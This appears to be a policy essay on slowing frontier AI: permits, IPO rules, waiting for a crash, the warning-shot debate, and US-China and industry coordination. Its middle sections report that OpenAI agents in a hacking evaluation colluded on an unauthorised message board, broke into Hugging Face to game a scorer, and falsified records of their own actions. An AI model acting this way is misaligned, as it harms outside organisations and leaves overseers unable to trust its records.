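The conditions attached to these approvals concern the building and its neighbours, and they are the same whether or not the computers inside train a dangerous model. Under a 2025 Texas law, a company that wants 75 megawatts or more for a site must show that it controls the land, pay at least $100,000 for a study of the grid connection and disclose whether it has made similar requests elsewhere in the state. New sites must also be able to cut their demand in a power emergency. Local campaigns are mostly about electricity bills, water and noise.

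Adding an AI safety condition to a building permit would be difficult. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that when officials demand land in return for a building permit, the demand must be connected to the project's effects, and it has since applied similar limits to demands for money. A county that required tests of an AI model in return for a permit would probably face a similar objection, and it would have nobody qualified to interpret the results. The developer could also move its project to another county. OpenAI had no such choice in 2025, because two states already supervised its charitable assets.

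Data-centre opponents may still slow AI without asking for any safety measures. Shulman complained that the pause proposed in 2023 left everyone free to build data centres, and refusing to connect them to the grid addresses that gap. But blocking a site delays whichever company planned to use it, however careful, and may move the computing power abroad. If the shortage of computing power that Alexander expects around 2028 arrives, approvals for new sites will become more valuable. Officials could then ask for much larger payments towards the grid, but they would still need a different legal power to ask for safer models.

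### Selling shares to the public

Anthropic's stock-market offering in November 2026 was subject to the ordinary American rules. A company that sells shares to the public must provide audited accounts and disclose significant lawsuits, the main risks to its business and any known trends likely to affect its income. Investors can sue if the prospectus misleads them. An AI developer's material risks can include an escaped model or a promise to stop training. The Securities and Exchange Commission reviews whether the disclosure is adequate, but it cannot reject a company because its models are dangerous if the company has disclosed the danger to investors.

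Under these rules, a company that exaggerates its safeguards in a prospectus can owe investors their losses, while the same exaggeration in a blog post may just embarrass it. Disclosure could also make a later pause in training easier to defend. If the company warns in its prospectus that it may pause for safety reasons, people who buy the shares have little ground for complaint when it does.

But they can still sell, and a falling share price hurts employees who hold stock and makes it harder to raise money. Preparing to list may create pressure even before a company has public shareholders. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* cites a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks, while it was cutting side projects ahead of a listing. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains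 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic has some legal protection because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against other interests and may put safety first. Under Delaware law, safety-minded shareholders who together own $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance those interests, though courts give directors wide discretion. Anthropic's pretraining delay suggests that public shareholders do not make every pause impossible, but nobody has yet seen how they would respond to a pause long enough to let a rival overtake the company.

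### The case for waiting for a crash

According to the cost-of-delay argument, officials have the most leverage when companies are growing fastest. Some safety campaigners instead think the best chance for strict rules would come just after a collapse in AI investment, when journalists turn hostile and executives lose political influence. Artists, environmentalists and workers with grievances against the industry could then join safety advocates in supporting limits on computing power, restrictions on data collection and liability for harmful products.

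American history gives this some support. Congress tightened accounting rules in 2002 after the dot-com crash and the failures of Enron and WorldCom, and it passed a major banking law in 2010 after the financial crisis. In both cases an industry that had resisted regulation for years was too discredited to stop it. But those laws dealt with the fraud and reckless lending that the failures had exposed. An AI crash would expose bad investments, and many people would conclude that the technology had never been powerful enough to be dangerous. The campaigners concede that rules aimed at human-level AI would become harder to pass.

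A crash would also change what officials could get through approvals. A company with $100 million left that loses $50 million for each month of delay would run out of money in two months, so it might quickly agree to almost any terms. But it could not pay for a $1 billion safety programme. It would also need fewer permits, because it would have stopped expanding. Officials could still get it to accept bans and make promises, since these would restrict it little while it has no money to build, and they might become useful if investment recovered.

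Less investment would probably also slow AI progress, giving lawmakers more time to use whatever they won. A crash is therefore worth preparing for, and draft laws on liability or computing power would be useful in a boom too. Waiting for a crash before acting is much riskier, because investment could keep growing until AI has surpassed people.

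## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the warning-shot argument

A crash in AI investment might make strict rules possible. So might a warning shot, meaning an AI failure serious enough to alarm governments but small enough to recover from. People who work on AI risk have argued about this second possibility for much longer. Governments rarely regulate a danger that exists only in forecasts. After a warning shot, campaigners could ask them to respond to a failure that everyone had seen, and measures that look impossible today, such as a pause or compulsory oversight, might become normal subjects of debate.

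In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". For years, people had made predictions about whether such an event would occur and what it would achieve, and those predictions can now be compared with what happened.

### Why smaller failures might come first

Several features of modern AI make a useful warning more likely than early writers on AI risk thought. They mostly expected AI to go from seeming harmless to being uncontrollable too quickly for anyone to learn from its mistakes. But developers replace their models often, so a model with aims of its own might expect its successor to have different ones, which would give it a reason to act early even if it would probably fail. AI abilities are also uneven, so a model that is excellent at hacking might misjudge how people will react and attempt something it cannot finish. And if progress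 is slow or stalls for a while, AI may spend years able to do harm but unable to take over.

Around the time of GPT-3, one researcher informally estimated a 90% chance that an AI would do something comparable to a crime, such as embezzling from a company, a 60% chance that one would deliberately cause destruction that made huge news, and a 20% chance that one would try and fail to take over the world. The researcher assumed that AI abilities would grow without sudden jumps and that nobody would have solved alignment by the time AI could do these things.

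### Why a warning might not come, or might not help

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger expects no warning shot for deception, one of the failures that worry researchers most. He defines a warning shot as obvious real-world harm from a model in use, so a laboratory test that catches a model lying does not count. He argues that a model with the goal of taking over the world could wait until it was able to succeed. If he is right, people would see accidents only from systems that did not wait, and could fix those systems without reducing the main danger.

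The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an immediate halt to frontier AI development, doubts that people would learn the right lesson from a warning shot. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any AI disaster people survive will almost certainly come from a system much weaker than superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could blame the terrorist and say they must hurry to build AI that defends against pandemics. The supplement also points out that by August 2025 researchers had already seen models lie, cheat and try to escape in tests, and that most people were unconcerned.

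It allows for one hopeful possibility, that politicians might use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but only if people who wanted the ban were already in government. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States similarly overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them an opportunity.

Another objection is that a disaster may make officials more worried about AI without improving the many other judgements that good policy depends on, such as which systems are dangerous and what would make them safer. Governments in a hurry might restrict the most careful developers and leave the reckless ones alone, or decide that AI is so powerful that they must invest more in it. Rules written in a panic can be hard to remove, and they could turn AI researchers against safety work in general.

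Some campaigners for a pause object to hoping for a warning shot. They find it callous to wish for a disaster, and they think it gives people an excuse to put off the slow work of persuading others. In their view, an event serves as a warning only to people who already know what it would mean and what to do next. If an AI system controlling intensive-care equipment killed thousands of patients, each hospital might first report a different cause, such as a power cut or a faulty update. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have stopped following the story.

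### Eight conditions for a successful warning

A 2026 framework turns these objections into a checklist. An event must be likely to happen, and early enough to leave time for a response. It must make a strong impression, unfold quickly enough that people experience it as a single moment, and surprise them. People must also believe that AI caused it, and turn against further AI development instead of concluding that they need more of it. A workable policy must also be ready, but the framework does not grade this condition because it depends little on the event.

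| Possible event | In its favour | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that someone starts with AI's help | Shocking, sudden and unexpected | Hard to prove AI's role; people may want AI to fight the disease |
| AI in military command | Already in use | Secret and gradual; commanders welcome it |
| Armed robots used against people | Very disturbing to watch | The public may get used to them or blame their makers and the police |
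| Much better AI-written drone software | Could alarm military leaders | Governments may respond by investing more |
| AI-assisted attack on power, fuel or water supplies | Disrupts daily life | Few people would be surprised; defenders may ask for more AI |

The framework concludes that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response, so people should act now. However, it judges each kind of event separately and accepts that several imperfect warnings might together achieve what no single one could. It also leaves AI that escapes human control, the kind of event closest to the Hugging Face incident, for later study.

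### What OpenAI's agents did in July

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with weaker safeguards than it applies to its public models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of them impossible.

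METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint inquiry with Redwood Research, describes how about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. In less than a week, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI calculates that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the 198 that its models had never solved.

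METR found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper that describes the test, and they believed the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Early reports said the agents wanted to steal the answers. Fortune (2026), for example, reported in July that they were looking for them in Hugging Face's datasets. Some agents did want answers to particular tasks, and OpenAI still names the search for solutions online as a main cause.

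Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond what OpenAI had asked of them. Some refused to take part for that reason, while others had doubts but continued when another agent told them to. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. They were trying to mislead the scorer and "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

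Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

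OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know the board existed. The company's monitoring software was not running on these tests. OpenAI later ran the software's current version on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

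The outside inquiry was narrow. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts. OpenAI limited them mostly to the events of 7 to 13 July, excluded its safeguards and planned remedies from review, and could remove confidential details from their report. METR admits that, while editing the report, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

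One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, gave her personal view separately in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026). She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped on their own, and was surprised by how many there were and by how willingly they risked failing their own tasks to help the group. She feels that the incident is more than halfway from the simple cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, though nobody can measure this impression. She also expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, a forecast that people can check in early 2027.

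Other developers soon found similar problems. Anthropic disclosed the three escapes that led to its summer pause, and Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that Google also disclosed a case of unauthorised access during a cybersecurity test.

### How politicians and companies reacted

Calls for regulation began at once. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) reports that by 22 July a member of the House had called the news "extremely alarming" and complained that no real regulations protected the public. MLex reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said the break-in showed the need to properly fund the federal body that assesses frontier models. A White House official said the body could "certainly benefit" from more resources but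 that hiring was difficult.

On 31 July, Public Citizen asked Congress to investigate in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026). In Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident demands urgent congressional oversight*, the group also asked Congress to consider compulsory incident reports, independent safety evaluations, security standards and oversight of exceptionally capable models before release.

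Lawfare observed that neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had called for regulation. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders need the same AI abilities as attackers and that open-source models are the fastest way to provide them, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that Sam Altman was in Washington in the last week of July to press for the quick release of OpenAI's latest model. Lawfare also noted that OpenAI had given Hugging Face access to the defensive abilities of the models that had attacked it, so the apology served as an advertisement.

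Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies announced a voluntary safety alliance. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* argued that such initiatives could not replace government rules. Some of the public was hostile to the subject. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the abuse its writer received on Bluesky after posting that the agents had left notes for one another.

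OpenAI's first pauses came in August, and the two reports came out on the 26th. About two weeks later Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, began an inquiry. He sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, which nonetheless said a safety law before the November election might be a remote possibility. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) shows that senators from both parties were concerned.

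### Lawsuits

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. It wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other organisations' computers without permission and to order safer development practices. Hugging Face did not join the suit, so LASST has to show that it was itself harmed. It says it had to divert resources from its normal work to explain the incident to regulators and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. An OpenAI spokesman called the break-in serious but the lawsuit "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

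In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX. According to the Russian trade site Sostav, they asked for a halt to further AI development, arguing that the companies cannot adequately control the systems they build. California's attorney general sued OpenAI a few days later. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports the suit's allegation that OpenAI made public only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it had admitted.

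### What the break-in caused and what only followed it

Obernolte, Hawley, California's attorney general and LASST all named the break-in as a reason for acting. Even without the break-in, OpenAI might have adopted some of its new security rules because of Astra's test results.

Hawley's motives are also mixed. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that he called OpenAI's leadership decisions "reckless" but also supported his inquiry with recent warnings that AI could threaten human existence. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. Wiblin believes that the break-in and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action, but does not try to separate their effects. The dates do not separate them either, because Hawley wrote seven weeks after OpenAI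 admitted its role but only two weeks after the detailed reports and within days of the resignation.

Public opinion is even harder to attribute to the incident. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development. He also thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for voters' backlash in November. But he gives no comparable poll from before July, and many people already disliked AI because of its effect on jobs or electricity bills.

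### How the predictions did

| Prediction | Record by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller failures will come before a catastrophe | Agents broke into outside companies | Correct so far |
| Uneven abilities will lead to clumsy attempts | Skilled hackers tried to defeat a check that did not exist | Correct |
| A warning shot will move governments | Inquiries and a state lawsuit, but no federal law before the election | Partly correct |
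| A deceptive system will wait and give no warning | Agents rarely tried to deceive people | Untested |
| People will blame something else and ask for more AI | Nobody seriously disputed AI's role, but companies promoted AI for defence | Half right |
| Fear will not bring understanding | The first account of the motive lasted five weeks | Mostly correct |
| Warnings work only on people who are prepared | Earlier warnings achieved less | Plausible |

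The break-in does not refute Hubinger's prediction, because these agents were not patient. They pursued a test score and left a huge written record of how they did it. A system that successfully hid its aims would produce no incident, so the absence of one proves little. The falsified transcripts are still a bad sign. Cotra says the investigators did not discover the agents' extensive efforts to manipulate records until their second-to-last day. She fears that future groups of agents could better hide what they did if they wanted to fool people.

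MIRI was right about how companies would respond but too pessimistic about whether people would recognise AI's part in the incident. Hugging Face concluded within days that an AI agent had acted without human direction, and OpenAI then confirmed that its models were responsible. But officials have mostly blamed OpenAI's carelessness, which the company could fix by running its tests better, without slowing AI development.

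MIRI had also predicted that a company would use training to reduce bad behaviour to a low level without finding its cause. OpenAI did better than that, tracing the incident partly to a training run that had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. But much of its remedy is further training, in which models earn rewards for stopping when a task is impossible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outsiders to check whether such countermeasures would address the causes.

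Officials did not panic, and most of their requests were modest, but at first they understood poorly what had happened. Even Cotra, who studies AI risk professionally, says she fundamentally misunderstood the incident until she saw the evidence. A law drafted in July would probably have treated the agents as if they had escaped separately, and failed to address the cooperation that made an attack on that scale possible.

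It is harder to judge how much preparation matters. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes Anthropic's November 2025 report that a Chinese state group had used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several successful hacking operations. The news made front pages and led to a congressional hearing, but the urgency faded within a month. Eight more months of argument may have prepared people to take the 2026 incident more seriously. But people directed the 2025 attacks, while nobody directed the one on Hugging Face, and that difference alone could explain the stronger response.

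The eight-part framework may explain why the response was not even stronger. The break-in was sudden and surprising, and AI clearly caused it, but it noticeably harmed few people. SGGP reports that the agents gained access to five customer datasets, and OpenAI says its own customers and services were unaffected. By comparison, the 2021 ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which did not involve AI, caused fuel shortages and panic buying in the American Southeast.

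### Drafting laws before the next incident

Congress needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override the president's veto. Democrats will have at least 250 and 56, so even if they all agreed, they would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks a warning shot could break the deadlock. It might be a similar break-in that shows agents seeking power over a long period or cuts off a service people use. At worst, it could be an attack on critical infrastructure or a pandemic caused by AI.

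Wiblin does not derive his figure of a 10- or 100-fold increase in willingness to act, but an example shows why it matters. Suppose a month of drafting raises the chance of a good law by 0.1 percentage points in today's politics and by one point after another shock. If there is a 30% chance that a shock comes in time to be useful, a month spent preparing for it adds 0.3 points on average, three times as much as a month spent on today's politics. With this tenfold increase, preparing is the better use of time whenever the chance of a useful shock is above 10%. With a hundredfold increase, that threshold falls to 1%.

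The calculation assumes that greater willingness produces proportionally better laws. Anyone who thinks that fear leads to bad policy will reject that assumption, but they also have a reason to draft laws early, because drafters can then carefully work out what frightened legislators will not have time to learn.

Wiblin also expects that most legislators in the debate would know less about AI than those who work on it now, and that the public would be much more involved. Drafters now try to interfere with companies as little as possible, but angry voters might want interference. He thinks informed groups would unite around a simple demand to "ban superintelligence". A statute would still have to specify which systems the ban covers, who checks compliance and what evidence would end it, and people are least likely to get those parts right in a week.

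Draft legislation could also address the gaps in the July investigation. METR had access because OpenAI invited it, and OpenAI decided what it could examine. One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, proposes a law requiring companies to admit investigators after incidents above a set level of severity. The model would be the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. METR says a full inquiry could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The law could therefore require a factual account within days and a study of the causes later, so that Congress would not have to rely on the company's first explanation.

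Nobody knows what the next incident will be, so one draft is not enough. If criminals use AI to shut down a water system, politicians will want better defences and controls on access. If AI agents act without human direction, the case for limits on training is much stronger. Safety researchers could also publish in advance what evidence would persuade them that a type of model should be halted. That would make it harder for companies, or the researchers themselves, to reinterpret the evidence later.

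Some of this can be done without waiting for a crisis. Wiblin sees signs that large majorities in Congress may already support compulsory incident reports and protection for company staff who speak out. These measures are the most urgent because nobody else can respond to a warning that a company keeps to itself. If California's figures are right, the public never heard about roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's losses of control.

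## Attempts by rival companies and countries to slow down together

Compulsory incident reports would also help rivals who want to slow down together, because each needs to know what the others are doing. OpenAI and Anthropic paused work separately in 2026, for days or weeks at a time. A longer slowdown would probably require all the leading companies, and eventually the United States and China, to slow down at the same time. Between July and November, company staff, chief executives and both countries' presidents took steps towards a joint slowdown, but none of them agreed to a limit on the speed of AI development.

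### When fear of losing control makes an agreement stable

Suppose two companies each decide whether to race or slow down. The payoffs in this table are invented, and company A's comes first in each pair.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rivals, A and B, must each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows down, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They both end up with 1, although they could both have had 3 by slowing down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the AI companies.

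Now suppose both companies fear losing control of a system they build in a hurry, and this fear cuts the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 2. Slowing together becomes stable, because a company that broke the agreement would get 2 instead of 3. But racing together is still stable, because a company that slowed down by itself would get 0 instead of 1. The outcome depends on whether each company trusts the other to slow down. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Slowing is better only when *p* is above one half.

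Slowing down together is harder with more rivals. If a company has four rivals that decide independently, and one defector would ruin the agreement, each rival must be about 84% likely to slow down for there to be a 50% chance that all four do.

As AI nears human level, rivals may grow more afraid of it, but the prize for winning also grows. A company with sole control of a system that could do most intellectual jobs could take over much of the economy's paid work. If that raised the payoff of racing alone from 2 to 6, both companies would race again. Rivals therefore gain reasons to coordinate near human level only if their fear grows faster than the prize. Fear also has to grow in the least worried company that could still win, because that company has the most to gain from breaking an agreement to slow down.

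### The July statement

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. The statement had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list made that day (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By the next day it had more than 1,200 (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

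More than 1,000 AI researchers signed a request for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. According to Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, they want the tools because AI might start to improve too fast for people to understand the new systems or keep them under control. They added that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

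Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and the head of safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. But The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* found that their published comments differed widely. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools themselves before the government became involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI went much further, describing a "deadly race" and writing that the companies must coordinate to slow it down if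 people are to survive.

The statement asked only for an option, which is why so many people could sign it. Gao and Sawyer would probably disagree about the first proposal to use that option. Still, thezvi makes a good case in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* for asking for nothing more. If companies and governments do no groundwork, they will either fail to coordinate when they need to or have to use much worse means to do so.

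Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. That same week he was in Washington pressing for the quick release of OpenAI's latest model. The two requests are consistent with the game, in which a company can sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still race until the others agree.

### Amodei's September essay and the charge of self-interest

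Amodei proposed a way to reach such an agreement in his 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he feared that swarms of rogue agents might take control of the internet, perhaps within six months. Under his plan, companies would first let independent safety reviewers work inside their laboratories. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their safety standards and pace, and governments would eventually negotiate global agreements.

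The order is sensible because a company can admit reviewers without waiting for anyone else, and their findings give rivals a reason to trust it. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting reviewers, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals that day.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes President Trump calling the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". He also feared that a slowdown would let China catch up.

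Other critics doubted the companies' motives. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* asks whether the call is "a Safety Pause or a Strategic Retreat". It contrasts the industry with the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and did much to keep recombinant DNA research from getting ahead of what was known about its risks. It argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves, but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

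Slowing down together would lengthen the leading companies' head start. If a follower is three months behind and everyone works at half speed, the follower needs six months to reach the leader's current position. Some signatories of the July statement similarly worried that any future system might favour a few large companies over smaller ones.

But a proposal can serve the person who makes it and still be right. Shulman wanted a leader to have a longer lead so that it would have time to spend on safety. The better test of motives is whether the leaders accept terms that put them at a disadvantage, such as reviewers who can publish unwelcome findings or a limit that restricts the leader first. Anthropic's winter delay in training its next model is modest evidence of sincerity, because it was costly and no rival had promised to match it.

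The accusation of self-interest is harder to answer when it comes from China. Amodei's plan includes strict limits on exports of AI chips, and in his essay he openly hoped to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. The state newspaper *China Daily* replied that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". Amodei believes authoritarian governments must not build advanced AI first, so he sees the lead as part of safety. In the game, export limits make China less likely to win a race, which lowers its payoff from racing. But if an agreement would keep China in second place, slowing together might be worth only 1.5 to China instead of 3, and even a frightened government would prefer the 2 it could get by racing alone.

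### The antitrust suit and the White House accord

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California, asking to represent subscribers across the country. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. The plaintiffs treat the executives' replies of 12 September as the main evidence, and the July statement as a sign that the coordination began earlier. The suit does not name Meta, although Meta's chief AI scientist signed the July statement.

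The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down by itself for safety, but argue that antitrust law does "not permit competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says he fears that AI could kill everyone if profit-seeking companies control its safety through private deals. The companies did not immediately respond to questions about the suit.

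A 1978 US Supreme Court ruling helps the plaintiffs. An engineers' society had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. But the AI companies have defences that the engineers lacked. The law generally lets competitors petition the government together, which should protect most of the July statement. The plaintiffs must also prove there was an agreement, and executives who praise an essay on the same day may not have promised one another anything. That second defence would weaken if the companies took Amodei's second step and settled on a common pace.

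Amodei anticipated the problem, writing that the government need not join the companies' discussions but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies could start work without an exemption or a new law. Both could be right, because companies can admit reviewers and publish test results without agreeing with each other to do so, but a shared limit on training would be legally risky.

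Informal encouragement from officials would not protect AI companies from antitrust liability if they agreed to slow down. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies could not excuse a scheme to raise prices by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved. However, the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his reporting rule, lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and gives participants a legal defence against antitrust suits. The federal government used this provision in 2020 so that competitors could coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. A president who wanted AI companies to agree on a pace could probably try this without waiting for Congress.

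Trump chose a weaker measure, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (his preferred name for AI), which he signed on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (called SpaceXAI in the suit). According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The promises cover only how each company supervises itself, so a company could keep all of them and still develop AI as fast as it likes. The accord could help a slowdown mainly because auditors could eventually give rivals information they trust, if companies let them publish it.

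### What the United States and China agreed

In 2024 Chinese President Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation on AI followed. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from groups outside government control.

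In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments set up the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, but the American one uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one uses "AI".

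An incident channel between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI's agents have already broken into an Australian government health-data portal. If agents did the same to a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an American attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

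But each government can share through the channel only the incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to share and appoint technical staff to share them. The United States has no general federal requirement that companies report such incidents, so a domestic reporting law would put in place much of what international reporting needs.

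Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced the most specific result on American television, an agreement between the presidents that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

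No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it will work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever a machine recommends. He expects AI mistakes to kill people repeatedly until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider. Even a well-defined rule would govern only how armies use AI, so it would not slow the companies developing it.

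Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new position for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China win, but reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. He said the trouble with super intelligence is that "it may be too super". In September he had dismissed the same fear as a hoax. His change of position is some evidence that visible danger can make a leader more willing to coordinate, though growing technology outages at home and his party's losses in the November election also gave him reasons to change it.

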